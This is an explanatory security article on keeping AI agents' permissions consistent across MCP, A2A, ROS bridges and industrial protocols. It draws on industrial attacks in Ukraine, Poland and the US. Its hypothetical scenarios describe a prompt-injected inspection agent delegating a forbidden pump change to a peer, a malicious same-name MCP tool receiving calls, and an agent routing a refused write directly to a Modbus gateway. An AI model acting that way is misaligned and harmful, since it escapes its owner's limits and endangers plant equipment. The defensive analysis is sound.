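A flipped picture does little harm, but a bridge that carried driving commands would pass them on the same way. The test covers one demonstration application and assumes that the attacker already controls a program on the system. It shows that the bridge can defeat SROS2, but it doesn't measure how many working robots use both.

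The paper proposes four general defences, none of them specific to the bridge. How much each would help there follows from the way the bridge works:

| Proposed defence | What it is meant to stop | Likely effect on the bridge problem |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict access to internal functions and command-line tools | Programs that escape their restrictions | Limited, because a program already in ROS 1 doesn't need them |
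| Tie each enclave to one specific program | Use of copied permission files | None, because the bridge uses its own files |
| Authenticate the sender of each message | False messages on shared topics | Little, because the proven sender would be the bridge |
| Inspect outside packages before installing them | Malicious code and accidental clashes between topic names | Some, if the inspection finds the malicious code |

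The first defence could also break legitimate programs that use the same functions. For the last defence, Xia and colleagues built a tool that reads a package's code and predicts which topics it will create. On 123 packages, it found 92.6% of the 539 topics they had identified by hand, with a false positive rate of about 3%. Because a bridge matches topics by name, the tool could help its owner spot a clash before installing a package. It would not show what a program will publish.

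A more direct remedy would be a bridge that copies only listed topics, and only in the direction the job requires. Sending images to the ROS 1 viewer but no commands back would have prevented the flipped picture, though it would also have disabled the viewer's flip button. Any ROS 1 program could still have read the images. To prevent that, the owner would have to keep untrusted programs off the ROS 1 network.

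Xia and colleagues told the ROS 2 development team about the escape from restrictions, the loose tie to security files and the abuse of the bridge. The team acknowledged the concerns and discussed them at a Project Management Committee meeting. The paper reports no change to the software as a result.

### When an agent asks a peer with wider permissions

Agents can lose a requester's limits even without a bridge, when one agent passes work to another. Suppose the maintenance department's scheduling agent is allowed to change the settings of pump 3, but the inspection agent is not. A misleading sentence in a supplier's document leads the inspection agent to ask the scheduling agent, over A2A, to raise the pump's speed limit. The scheduling agent calls the pump's MCP server with its own credentials. Those credentials are valid, so the server makes the change.

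Hatami, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Agents in Cyber-Physical Systems*, repeat a warning from earlier research that when A2A is combined with MCP, a compromised agent can bypass its isolation from a peer's tools by delegating to that peer. The warning comes from analysis, and their survey does not test it.

To catch such a request, a checkpoint needs more than the identity of the agent that made the final call. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, separates a record of who passed authority to whom, from the user through the agents to the tool, from a record of where the content behind an action came from. In the example, the first would show that the inspection agent had no authority over settings to pass on, and the second would show that the idea came from a supplier's document. The pump's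 server has neither record, only the scheduling agent's credentials.

Surapani and colleagues therefore treat prompt injection as a form of the confused deputy problem. In prompt injection, text that a model reads as data steers it as an instruction would. The document's author has no authority at the plant but acts with the user's authority through the agent.

The owner has to state which services the scheduling agent may perform for which requesters, and the agent needs the requester's identity to apply those rules. Limiting the scheduling agent to what the requester could do itself would be safe, but it would defeat much of the purpose of delegation. The inspection agent asks for a repair booking because it cannot make one itself, just as a bank customer may ask a teller for cash without being allowed into the vault.

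Whether the owner can impose this rule depends on who runs the other agent. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, distinguishes systems under one organization, systems that several organizations share under agreed rules, and open environments with no central authority. The plant's owner can configure the scheduling agent if it belongs to the plant. If it belongs to the pump's supplier, the owner needs an agreement with the supplier. An unknown agent on the internet may not accept any rule.

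### Why a scope carries less than the policy

MCP takes its tokens and scopes, or named permissions, from OAuth, a standard that lets a user give a program access to a service without handing over a password. The owner's policy was to report on pump 3, to the maintenance department, during the day shift. A scope for the reporting tool might be called "create tickets", which specifies the kind of action but not the pump or the recipient. The token's expiry time can cover the shift, but the limits on pump and recipient have to come from the ticket server's own rules, which the plant's owner may not control.

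According to Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices*, a common mistake is for a server to rely on a token's scopes without its own authorization logic. Tokens can also start out too broad. If a server does not specify which scopes a request needs, the client should ask for every scope in the server's published list because, the project explains, a general-purpose client usually lacks the knowledge to choose among them. The project intends that list to be minimal. The agent's authority can also grow during a task, because clients add new scopes to their old ones.

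*AI Identity* (2026) describes the principle of scope attenuation, under which each agent in a delegation chain should pass on the same permissions it received or a subset of them. OAuth assumes that a person is present, but agents often act long after the person has left and call several services in one task. Without modification, OAuth encourages developers to let the agent reuse the user's own token or to give it a broad, fixed key. If the inspection agent used the technician's token, the pump's server could not tell the two apart, so it could not apply the ban on changing settings to the agent alone.

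An OAuth extension called token exchange can identify each party separately. A token can state that the scheduling agent is acting for the inspection agent, which is acting for the technician. But *Bounded Agents* (2026) points out that recording this chain does not narrow the permissions passed along it. When the server issues a token, OAuth's delegation mechanisms determine whether a client may act for a user at a particular resource. They do not calculate a smaller set of permissions for each step, forbid dangerous combinations of permitted actions, or take account of what the agent has already done.

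Narrowing a permission also requires knowing which of two permissions is narrower. "Read pump 3" is narrower than "read every pump", but whether "start a measurement" is narrower than "operate the pump" depends on the equipment. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) accepts that such orderings differ between fields, and notes that limiting the resources an agent can reach is easier than limiting everything it might do with them. Cryptography can stop later agents from widening a scope, according to Zhou and Zhang, but a language model may have chosen the original scope. If that scope was too broad, signed limits that travel with the request would preserve the mistake.

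### Why MCP servers may not pass a token on

An MCP server often has to call another service. For example, the reporting tool's server may send each ticket to a separate ticket system. The easiest method is to forward the token that the agent's client presented. This might seem to solve the problem of the missing requester, because the user's identity would arrive with the request.

The specification forbids it. Under Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026), a server that needs a token for another service must use a separate one, issued by that service's authorization server. The project's guidance gives several reasons:

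- Services may base rate limits, validation and monitoring on whom a token is for, so a token used in the wrong place can bypass these controls.
- The second service's logs may attribute a request to someone other than the server that sent it, which makes an incident harder to investigate.
- If several services accept the same token, an attacker who compromises one of them can use it at the others.

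The second service may also assume that the first has checked the token. If the first only passed it along, neither service has checked it. A scope that one service issued might also mean something different at the next.

The ban protects the boundary between services, but it does not pass the owner's policy from one service to the next. If the reporting server logs in to the ticket system under its own account, the ticket system identifies the same client for every user, much as Tymshare's operating system could identify only the compiler. If the server instead obtains a token on the technician's behalf, the ticket system can apply the technician's permissions, but these are broader than the agent's. In both cases, the reporting server is the last component that can identify the agent, so it has to enforce the agent's limits before it calls the ticket system.

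Consent can get lost in the same position. Some MCP servers act as proxies that connect many clients to an outside service under one shared identity. If that service has a record of a user approving the proxy, it may not ask again when a different client connects through it. A malicious client could then gain access as that user without the user's approval. The specification requires such a proxy to obtain consent for each client before contacting the outside service. The project's guidance also requires the consent page to name the client and show the permissions it requests.

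According to *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization* (Dissanayaka, 2026), the July 2026 revision sets firm requirements based on lessons from confused deputy failures and from tokens used at the wrong service. These requirements apply only to servers that use MCP's authorization, which remains optional.

### Combining protocols with different ideas of identity

The problem grows when the two sides of a bridge also disagree about what counts as proof of identity. In February 2026, Anbiaee, Rabbani and colleagues (2026), in *Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols*, compared MCP, A2A, the Agent Network Protocol (ANP) and Agora, a protocol in which agents negotiate their own message formats by exchanging documents. Their assessment implies four different starting points:

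| Protocol | Basis for identity |
|---|---|
| MCP | Tokens can identify clients, but clients recognize servers and tools by name and description |
| A2A | Tokens authenticate agents, which describe themselves in cards with no global check for duplicate names |
| Agora | Agents declare their own identity, and proof is optional |
| ANP | Agents have cryptographic identifiers |

Anbiaee and colleagues argue that combining the protocols creates openings for confusion, downgrades to weaker protection, and relay attacks, in which someone reuses a message or credential outside its intended setting. For example, an agent in Agora might claim to be the plant's maintenance scheduler and reach an A2A agent through a bridge. The bridge logs in with a valid token, so the A2A agent receives an authenticated request even though the original sender never proved its identity. ROS 2 had the same problem with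 messages from ROS 1.

The paper bases this claim about combinations on the protocols' designs and does not report connecting any two of them. Anbiaee and colleagues also produced their risk ratings by analysis. They identified twelve weaknesses and judged how likely and how harmful each would be in each protocol, without data on real incidents. For the stage when agents are running, they rated MCP and Agora as high risk overall, A2A as moderate and ANP as mixed. Some of their judgments are open to dispute. For instance, they write that MCP agents share their whole context with tools, although MCP's architecture is designed to keep servers from reading the whole conversation.

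They tested one weakness, and only in MCP. Two servers, one legitimate and one malicious, each offered a payment tool with the same name. A test client had to choose between them, and the researchers ran 100 trials of each arrangement:

| How the client chose | Arrangement | Calls that went to the malicious server |
|---|---|---|
| First match in a fixed list or a directory | Legitimate server first | 0 of 100 in each |
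| First match in a fixed list or a directory | Malicious server first | 100 of 100 in each |
| Best match to the task | Legitimate tool had the more convincing description | 0 of 100 |
| Best match to the task | Malicious tool had the more convincing description | 100 of 100 |
| Best match, with ties broken at random | Identical descriptions | 52 of 100 |

The results follow almost directly from the rules for choosing a server, and 52 out of 100 is about what a coin toss would produce. They confirm that a tool's name doesn't establish who provides it. The experiment used a minimal client built for the purpose and a version of MCP from before the July 2026 revision, so the results don't show how often commercial clients choose the wrong server.

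Here the request's recipient is uncertain, rather than its sender. At pump 3, an agent permitted to use the ticket tool could send its report to a stranger's tool of the same name, which would break the restriction to the maintenance department. Anbiaee and colleagues propose binding each tool to its provider with digital signatures. For connections between protocols, they propose a common minimum of identity, capability and provenance information, each tied to the protocol in which it was established. While these remain proposals, a host can identify each tool by its server as well as its name, and refuse to load a tool whose name is already taken.

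## Devices and servers that obey any well-formed command

The remedies so far depend on every request to pump 3 passing through a checkpoint. But an ordinary Modbus controller carries out any well-formed write, whoever sends it, and the pump's controller may also take commands from an engineer's laptop, a supplier's modem or any other computer on the plant's network. If it does, the policy in the agent's MCP server covers only the requests that go through that server.

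Complete mediation, as described in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975), requires a check on every access to every object, which in turn requires a foolproof way to identify the source of each request. In a plant, either the controller can check each command itself, which ordinary Modbus does not provide for, or the network can be built so that only the checkpoint can send it commands. Either way, the checks must also cover other ways into the controller, such as its configuration page and firmware updates, because someone who can replace the pump's program can change how the pump runs without writing to its speed limit.

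Agents make the routes harder to list. As Wei and Xiong point out, complete mediation traditionally assumed that trusted code had fixed the stream of requests, which is not true of an agent. Suppose the inspection agent can also run programs on a computer inside the plant. If the MCP server refuses a write, the agent could try to finish the job by sending the same write straight to the Modbus gateway.

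### Ukraine's power grid, 2015 and 2016

On 23 December 2015, attackers cut power to about 225,000 customers of three Ukrainian distribution companies for several hours. E-ISAC, through which North American grid operators share warnings, examined the attack with the SANS Institute in *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016). The attackers took over operators' workstations and used the companies' own control software to open circuit breakers. They also overwrote the firmware of the gateways that connected the substations' serial equipment to the network. The control rooms could then no longer close the breakers remotely, so crews had to drive to the substations and close them by hand.

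E-ISAC and SANS concluded that malware called BlackEnergy helped the attackers get in, and that they then operated the breakers themselves. Early reports had blamed the malware for the outage. A checkpoint between the control room and the substations would have received ordinary commands from an authorized workstation, so Saltzer and Schroeder's requirement to identify the source of a request matters as much as the check itself.

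Part of Kyiv lost power for about an hour on 17 December 2016. *Win32/Industroyer* (Cherepanov, 2017), a report from the security company ESET, describes the malware that was probably responsible. The malware had modules for four industrial protocols: IEC 60870-5-101 and 60870-5-104, which grid operators use to control substations remotely; IEC 61850; and OPC DA, a predecessor of OPC UA. Writing these modules was much like writing MCP servers for an agent, since both involve expressing one intention in the terms of each protocol. The breakers carried out the commands because they were well-formed and the protocols required nothing more.

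It is less certain how much damage the attackers wanted. Slowik (2019), then at the industrial security company Dragos, argued in *CRASHOVERRIDE* that they also meant to disable protective relays so that restoring the power would cause physical harm. That part failed because of mistakes in the attackers' code.

### Pipedream and the heating in Lviv

In April 2022, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and three other federal bodies warned of a set of tools for attacking Schneider Electric and Omron controllers and OPC UA servers. Dragos called the set Pipedream. Investigators found it before any known destructive use, and the agencies did not say who had built it. One component used Modbus to gather information about its targets, according to the Dragos brief *Impact of FrostyGoop ICS Malware on Connected OT Systems* (Graham, Ahlers and O'Meara, 2024).

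Graham and colleagues mainly discuss FrostyGoop, the first malware known to have disrupted industrial equipment through Modbus. They assess that attackers used it against a heating company in Lviv, Ukraine, on 22 and 23 January 2024. The attackers sent Modbus commands from their own machines to the heating controllers, which then reported inaccurate measurements, and the system ran incorrectly. More than 600 apartment buildings lost their heating in sub-zero temperatures, and repairs took almost two days. The attackers also replaced the controllers' firmware with an older version that lacked the monitoring the company used.

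FrostyGoop can read values, write a single value, and write several values over Modbus. A gateway that passed only reads from unfamiliar machines would have stopped the writes. No such gateway protected the heating controllers in Lviv, because the company had not properly separated its router, servers and controllers from one another, and fixed network routes led directly to the controllers.

Several details remain unsettled. The Dragos account relies on information from Ukraine's security service, but the same service told The Record that the attack had affected more than 600 households and that the company had quickly restored service. Six hundred households might fill only a few apartment buildings. Graham and colleagues think the attackers may have entered through a flaw in a router. Unit 42, a research group at Palo Alto Networks, could not confirm this and suggests they may have entered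 through controllers exposed to the internet. The link between FrostyGoop and Lviv is also an assessment, supported by a configuration file that named a controller of the same make.

### Poland, December 2025

On 29 December 2025, during cold, snowy weather, hackers attacked at least 30 Polish wind and solar farms, a manufacturer, and a plant that supplies heat to almost half a million customers. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* from CERT Polska, the country's computer emergency team, compares the attacks to arson because their only purpose was destruction.

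At the farms, the attackers got in through firewalls whose remote-access service did not require multi-factor authentication. Much of the equipment behind the firewalls still had its factory passwords. The attackers logged in and loaded corrupted firmware into some of the units that connect a farm to the grid operator, and they deleted the system files of others. They also reset the serial converters, gateways like those attacked in 2015, and gave them new passwords and unreachable addresses to slow repairs. The grid operators lost contact with the farms, but the farms kept generating electricity. CERT Polska found that the grid would have stayed stable even if all 30 had stopped. At the large heat plant, security software blocked malware meant to destroy the company's data.

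A smaller plant, which heats the homes of about 50,000 people, came under attack the same morning. Investigators took more than three months to reconstruct the attack, which is the clearest example here of a rule that protected one access route but left another open. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* traces the intrusion to a wind farm elsewhere on the grid.

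The grid operator communicated with such sites over a private mobile network. The operator required all traffic to a farm's control unit to travel over a serial link in DNP3, an industrial protocol, and the router at this wind farm was set up that way. But the router also had an ordinary network connection for administration, and nobody had set any requirements for it. The attackers already controlled the farm's firewall, so they could reach the router through that connection and continue into the mobile network. Any device on that network could connect to any other, including a controller at the heat plant that still had its factory password and was connected to the plant's control systems.

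Once inside, the attackers tried to log in to the heat plant's firewall and failed, then failed again three days later. The firewall worked as intended, but this made no difference because the attackers had come in behind it.

On 29 December, according to the plant's staff, the attackers switched Siemens controllers into stop mode and locked them with a password. The steam turbine and a water treatment system shut down. The operators reset the controllers and reloaded their programs from backups, and no customer lost heat or electricity. The plant at first suspected a contractor's engineers, who were doing maintenance at the time, and reported the failure for information only. CERT Polska investigated because it knew of the other attacks.

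Investigators disagree about who was responsible. CERT Polska attributes the campaign to Static Tundra, a group linked to Russia's Federal Security Service, while ESET and Dragos attribute it with moderate confidence to a different group (The Hacker News, 2026). Rescana's *CERT Polska Report* identifies that group as Sandworm, which is associated with Russian military intelligence. CERT Polska acknowledges in its report, quoted in Security Affairs' *Cyberattacks Disrupt Communications at Wind, Solar, and Heat Facilities in Poland*, that no one had publicly tied Static Tundra to destructive activity before.

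### American controllers in 2026, and the first reports of AI

Attackers of US sites often faced even fewer barriers, because the controllers were directly on the internet. The FBI's *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), a joint advisory with six other agencies, covers attacks since at least March on government services, water and energy. The attackers used the manufacturers' own programming software to connect to the controllers, then copied and altered their programs. Some changes disabled alarms and automatic shutdowns, so equipment could become unsafe without the operators knowing. At one site, the new program kept the process running but overrode the instructions that held it within safe limits. A few victims suffered disruption and financial loss.

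Attacks on water utilities followed in late July, and within days the FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency had counted reports from at least seven states (FBI, *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers*, 2026). The attackers changed the controllers' network addresses and passwords, which cut off the operators. Some utilities lost water pressure, and some had flooding. CISA (2026) reported boil-water notices and long periods of manual operation.

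The totals grew during August, though they count different things. Attackers targeted over 30 systems in Minnesota alone, according to *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front* (McLaughlin, 2026). SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* (2026) reports that CISA observed malicious activity against more than 100 exposed water systems nationwide in July, most commonly through PLCs wired directly to a cellular modem. The targeted systems did not necessarily fail. The agencies' July alerts do not name the attackers, but officials suspect a link to Iran, according to CBS News' *At least 12 states report cyberattacks on water systems*.

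The NSA's *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026) reports that unnamed attackers were using AI to write scripts that exploit known weaknesses in Siemens controllers and pose as legitimate monitoring tools. The five US agencies that jointly issued the advisory in August judged that the activity was probably reconnaissance and preparation, and they list only possible harms. AI reportedly made the tools quicker and easier to write. The advisory does not describe an AI agent breaking its policy.

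It is still relevant to plants that use agents. Its warning signs include activity outside working hours and connections that look more like a script than a human operator, and an inspection agent shows both. If the agent for pump 3 connects from the same computers as everyone else, the security team will either chase false alarms or learn to ignore a useful warning sign. Having all the agent's requests come from one known server avoids this, because any other automated reader then stands out.

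### How often translation was to blame

| Incident | What the equipment accepted | Part played by translation |
|---|---|---|
| Ukraine, 2015 | Breaker commands from the operators' own software | Attackers disabled gateways, which had translated correctly |
| Ukraine, 2016 | Valid grid commands from malware | Attackers wrote their own module for each protocol |
| Pipedream, 2022 | No known destructive use | None reported |
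| Lviv, 2024 | Modbus writes from the attackers' machines | None reported |
| Polish wind and solar farms, 2025 | Factory passwords and corrupted firmware | Attackers disabled serial converters |
| Smaller Polish heat plant, 2025 | A factory password at the entrance, then changes to the controllers' operating mode | None reported |
| US controllers, 2026 | Altered programs, new addresses and new passwords | None reported |

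In these incidents, the equipment correctly interpreted the attackers' commands and carried them out. None of the accounts describes a protocol mismatch like the one in Trend Micro's laboratory, where a read became a write. Attackers targeted gateways in 2015 and 2025 because a plant takes longer to recover without them.

An attacker needs a mismatch only to get past a working checkpoint, and most of these sites had no checkpoint in front of the device. Where a checkpoint did work, as the heat plant's firewall did, the attackers had another way in. These cases therefore provide little evidence about sites that check every command, where a translation fault would be one of the few openings left.

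Mismatches would also be hard to find afterwards. At the smaller heat plant, the attackers wrecked the controller they had come through, and the operators erased the logs of the others when they reset them to factory settings. Even so, seven cases have a simpler explanation, which is a good reason for the owner of pump 3 to start with the unguarded routes. Closing them makes the gateway's translation more important, because the whole policy then depends on it.

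### Drones and robots that do not ask who is calling

The second version of MAVLink lets a sender sign each message with a secret key that the receiver also holds, but only if somebody turns signing on. GCVE's *PX4 Autopilot Missing authentication for critical function* (2026), a public vulnerability database entry dated 31 March 2026, reports that without signing, anyone with access to the MAVLink connection can send the autopilot any message, including one that opens a command line on the drone. With signing on, the autopilot rejects unsigned messages. The entry lists no known exploitation. In the accompanying CISA advisory, PX4's developers recommend signing on every link except USB.

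A signature proves only that the sender has the key. The second program from earlier, with its own MAVLink connection to the drone, could still bypass the server's geofence check if it shared the key. An owner could prevent this by giving the key only to the drone's MCP server, so that every command has to go through it. But the safety pilot needs a way to take over if the server fails, so in practice at least one more controller will hold a key that someone has to keep secure.

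Robots have been found exposed in the same way. In *Scanning the Internet for ROS* (2018), DeMarinis, Tellex and colleagues scanned the IPv4 address space and found more than 100 systems running the Robot Operating System (ROS) that anyone could reach, though not all of them ran a physical robot. With the owners' consent, they viewed camera images from a robot in a university laboratory and moved it. The scan is old and looked for ROS 1, so it doesn't show how many ROS 2 robots are exposed today.

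### Four in ten MCP servers

MCP servers are new, and authentication for them is well documented, so age doesn't explain why many lack it. The figure of about 41% without authentication that Wei and Xiong cite comes from Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*. They took 28,715 candidate addresses from two search engines for internet-connected devices, sent each an MCP greeting, and kept the 7,973 live servers that replied correctly. Two researchers checked 100 of these by hand and found one that wasn't an MCP server.

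| Authentication | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,233 | 40.55% |
| OAuth | 2,428 | 30.45% |
| Fixed token or key | 2,312 | 29.00% |

The headline number somewhat overstates the danger, because most of the open servers that Zhou and colleagues randomly sampled were tests or demonstrations with no apparent sensitive data. A server that only searches public documentation may not need a login. But one open server, which a company had meant for internal use, let any caller query more than 5,000 customer records containing names, phone numbers and addresses. Even if the company's own agents followed a careful policy, that would not have protected the records from anyone else's agents.

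Servers with authentication also had flaws. Zhou and colleagues tested 119 servers that used OAuth and found at least one flaw in each, 325 in total. They could test only servers that let new clients register automatically and outsiders log in. This excluded 316 servers behind strict company controls, so the sample probably underrepresents better-protected servers.

A later study, *Exposed by Design* (2026), found about 640 active servers in July 2026 and audited 414 of them. It found authentication deficiencies in 380, or 92%. That category includes problems other than a missing login, so the figure does not mean that exposure had doubled since the spring. The population also changes quickly, with 193 of the 464 servers found in one run absent from the next, three days later. An owner who checks the plant's MCP servers once a year would miss most of those that appear and disappear between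 checks.

Both studies cover only servers that outsiders can find, not those inside company networks, where the server for pump 3 would normally be.

### "Our network is isolated"

Plant engineers can fairly argue that a controller needs no login if no outsider can reach it. But Graham and colleagues counted more than 46,000 Modbus devices on the public internet in 2024. Taking those offline would remove the easiest targets.

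The smaller Polish heat plant is the counterexample, because no internet survey would have counted its controller. CERT Polska first assumed that somebody had accidentally exposed the controller to the internet, but checked and found that nobody had. The private mobile network seemed like part of the plant, but the plant did not run it and could not see who else was on it. CISA likewise warns that operators, suppliers and contractors have installed cellular modems that appear in no inventory.

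The FBI lists private mobile networks among the ways to protect a controller that is now reachable through a modem. CERT Polska says plants should trust such a network no more than the internet if they can't verify its security. The two recommendations are compatible if the mobile operator prevents devices from contacting one another and the plant filters incoming traffic. Without those steps, a utility that followed the FBI's suggestion could recreate the arrangement that failed in Poland.

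An agent whose language model runs in a data center also weakens a plant's isolation, because something inside the plant has to exchange messages with the outside. If the agent only needs to inspect, the plant can use a one-way gateway, which lets data out but nothing back in. The NSA recommends such gateways, where appropriate, for the databases that record a plant's measurements. The agent could then read a copy of pump 3's vibration data outside the plant. The rule "May not change any settings" would hold for that connection without any translation, since no command could travel inward. However, the agent could not start a new measurement either.

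### "The equipment is too old"

Much industrial equipment was designed before hostile commands were a concern, and utilities can't replace it all at once. The attackers who targeted water utilities went after two controller models, the MicroLogix 1100 and 1400, and the FBI's notice urges owners to plan for replacing equipment that manufacturers no longer support. For such devices, the only affordable way to check commands is often to put a newer gateway in front of them.

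The age of the equipment explains less of the Polish attacks. Some of the controllers with corrupted firmware could have verified a digital signature before accepting an update, but the feature was off on every one of them. A flaw that has since been fixed might have let the attackers bypass the check anyway. If the installers had followed the manufacturer's instructions, they would have disabled the vulnerable account on certain protective relays. On operators' computers where the password had been changed, the attackers tried to break the new one, failed, and left the machine undamaged.

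MAVLink signing and MCP authorization are both available but off by default. An owner can change a default in an afternoon, but a missing feature may have to wait for the next generation of equipment.

### "Blocking the wrong command is dangerous too"

This objection is the hardest to answer, because a checkpoint that refuses an operator in an emergency can cause the harm it was meant to prevent. The recent attacks in Poland and at the American water utilities support the objection, since the attackers set new passwords so that the controllers' own authentication would lock out the legitimate operators.

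An unrestricted stop command can do harm, though a common compromise is to check every command except stop. At the smaller heat plant, attackers shut down the turbine by putting the controllers into stop mode. Pump 3 cools something, so stopping it could be worse than running it at the wrong speed. The separate route for an emergency stop is therefore safer as a physical button at the pump than as a network command that any program could send.

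A physical check on changes is useful for the same reason. The FBI advises utilities to keep the key switch on a controller in its "run" position, which blocks changes to the program, configuration and firmware by any route, and to turn it only for maintenance. Operators should first confirm that the program is sound, because the switch will protect a malicious program just as well. At remote sites, urgent repairs have to wait until somebody arrives with the key.

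Refusing the agent by mistake does little harm, since a technician can read the gauge in person. The danger arises when operators share the agent's route and rules, because a control tightened for the agent then restricts them too. The FBI's advice to practice manual operation helps with either kind of failure, since a crew that can run the pumps by hand can tolerate a gateway that sometimes refuses commands.

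## Changing or withdrawing a permission everywhere

Policy drift occurs when a policy's meaning comes to differ between routes, even though every translation is correct. It happens when the owner changes the policy and the change reaches components at different times. It also happens when a component keeps an old credential, runs an older version of a protocol, or offers a tool that has changed since the owner approved it.

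Suppose the inspection of pump 3 is under way at 10:00 when the owner cancels it and withdraws all the agent's permissions. The drone's server looks up the current policy before every command. The pump uses secure Modbus, and its controller checks certificates only when a connection opens. The reporting tool's server asks the authorization server whether a token is still valid, but reuses each answer for 60 seconds. The delays below are illustrative:

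| Time | Event | Drone | Pump controller | Reporting tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9:45:00 | The controller accepts the agent's connection | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| 9:59:50 | The reporting server confirms the agent's token | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| 10:00:00 | The owner withdraws all permissions | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| 10:00:02 | The new policy reaches the drone's server | Refused | Allowed | Allowed |
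| 10:00:50 | The reporting server's stored answer runs out | Refused | Allowed | Refused |
| 10:45:00 | The connection ends and the controller refuses a new one | Refused | Allowed until now | Refused |

The agent's permissions are inconsistent for almost 45 minutes. For 48 seconds after the drone stops accepting the agent's commands, the agent can still send a report with the photographs it has already taken.

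If t₀ is the moment of withdrawal and tᵢ is the moment when route i starts refusing requests, the disagreement lasts max(tᵢ) − min(tᵢ), and the owner's exposure lasts max(tᵢ) − t₀. Exposure is the better measure because if the drone's server and the reporting server also kept accepting requests until 10:45, the disagreement would disappear but the plant would be less safe.

The 60-second figure comes from Körbächer, who points out that a revoked token keeps working for as long as a server stores its answers. Other arrangements take longer. When an authority publishes lists of revoked certificates, a new revocation appears only in the next list, according to Red Hat's *Revoking Certificates and Issuing CRLs*. A server that loads its credentials at startup may keep using them until somebody restarts it. Wei and Xiong want messages to carry the grant version, but this would help only at a checkpoint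 that already knew of a newer version.

### Robots that keep permissions they have lost

In *On the (In)Security of Secure ROS2*, Deng, Xu and colleagues (2022) studied failed permission withdrawals in a fleet of robots. They assumed that the owner had configured SROS2 correctly and that an attacker fully controlled one robot.

They searched for flaws with a model checker, a program that explores the states a model can reach and reports any that break a stated rule. ROS 2 has more than 500,000 lines of code, far too many to model in full. The researchers drew a graph of the functions involved in communication, removed those that only handle errors, and so cut 1,283 nodes to 89. From these they picked out 23 key functions by hand. Their model had three kinds of process: the owner, the programs on the robots, and the DDS participants that send and receive messages for those programs. They ran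 it on an official example with two programs and two topics, and tested six properties drawn from ROS 2's own threat model:

- Every program may use at least one topic.
- Every topic has at least one permitted publisher and one permitted receiver.
- A participant's permissions to publish always match the owner's policy.
- A participant's permissions to receive always match the owner's policy.
- A participant publishes or receives only where its own permissions allow.
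- A program that receives a topic's messages learns nothing else about their publishers.

The two properties about matching in effect define "no drift". Deng and colleagues write the one for publishing as □(pubᵢⱼ = ppubᵢⱼ) for every program i and topic j, where pubᵢⱼ is the owner's decision, ppubᵢⱼ is the permission the participant holds, and □ means "always". The equation can hold at launch and fail as soon as the owner changes pubᵢⱼ. A participant with outdated permissions can still satisfy the fifth property by obeying the permissions it has, so a test of whether each checkpoint follows its own rules would not detect that they are outdated.

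The researchers used violations found by the model checker to identify four vulnerabilities, each present in all three ROS 2 versions they examined. Two of them let a program keep access that should have been withdrawn. When the owner replaces a permission file, the old file still has a valid signature, so a compromised robot can keep using it. DDS also loads permissions only when a participant starts, so a program that never restarts keeps its old ones. The other two vulnerabilities reveal information. Default settings left details about participants unencrypted, and permission files in official examples listed other programs' permissions in readable text. The method confirms that these flaws are real but can't rule out others.

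The researchers then tested the flaws in simulated workplaces published by Open Robotics, the organization that maintains ROS 2. At an airport, a cleaning robot received new permissions for each zone and kept the old ones, until it could operate the automatic doors in every zone and block other robots. On a campus, a delivery robot kept its access to a topic for positions and sent false positions to it, which led the controller to steer another robot into an obstacle. In a clinic, a robot used the unencrypted details to record where the other robots were and infer their tasks.

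Three physical TurtleBot3 robots running a warehouse application gave similar results. The victim robot drove into walls and other robots when its obstacle avoidance was off. When obstacle avoidance was on, the robot stopped because avoiding the obstacle conflicted with its commands.

### A fix that does not need the robot's cooperation

An owner could address the first flaw by revoking certificates and the second by making every participant leave and rejoin. Deng and colleagues consider this incomplete, since an owner can't supervise every robot over an unreliable network. They propose encrypting each message so that only currently permitted programs can read it. Receivers also discard messages from any sender missing from their current list. To withdraw a permission, the owner sends new lists to the other programs, which doesn't require the compromised robot's cooperation.

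This scheme stopped the physical attacks that had exploited the two withdrawal flaws and the unencrypted details. It added about 4 milliseconds to each message. Processor use rose from 42.5% to 62.9% in a navigation task and from 45.2% to 72.3% in an exploration task, and a small robot might not be able to handle the increase. The scheme does not stop a robot from flooding the others with messages. Drift can also still occur in another way, because an honest robot that is out of radio range when the new lists go out will continue to trust the withdrawn robot.

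The maintainers adopted much less than the paper proposed. According to the abstract, the latest SROS2 implements the suggested mitigation, but according to the body of the paper, the maintainers documented how to revoke certificates by hand, and no complete, automated solution existed. The encryption scheme is a separate Python package.

### What current ROS 2 releases do

Since the Humble release of 2022, a ROS 2 program has honored a revocation list placed in its enclave, the folder of security files it runs under, according to ROS 2 documentation's *Release Humble Hawksbill*. In SROS2's tutorial, the owner still has to create the list by hand and link it into the enclave of the program that should refuse the revoked one. An owner with forty robots has to get the list to all of them, and any robot left out will keep communicating with the revoked program.

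Revocation is also poorly suited to changing a policy, because it withdraws a program's whole identity. To remove access to one topic, the owner has to revoke the program's certificate, issue a new identity with a narrower permission file, and restart the program. The new identity probably needs a new name as well. The example file in ROS 2 documentation's *Setting access controls* grants permissions to a program by name, so an old file could match a new certificate with the same name. That example is valid for ten years, so an old file like it could remain usable long after the change.

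Whether permissions can be changed while a program runs depends on the DDS product. *Matching the dynamic nature of ROS to the static nature of DDS security*, a discussion in the ROS security working group, found a mechanism for this in the DDS standard but not in Fast DDS at the time. A flaw published in December 2025 suggests that revocation remains difficult in Fast DDS. NIST's *CVE-2025-67108 Detail* (2025) reports that Fast DDS 3.3 validated revocation improperly, and classes the weakness partly as a failure to check again after the initial check. Ubuntu's *CVE-2025-67108* (2025) gives the flaw the maximum severity score of 10.

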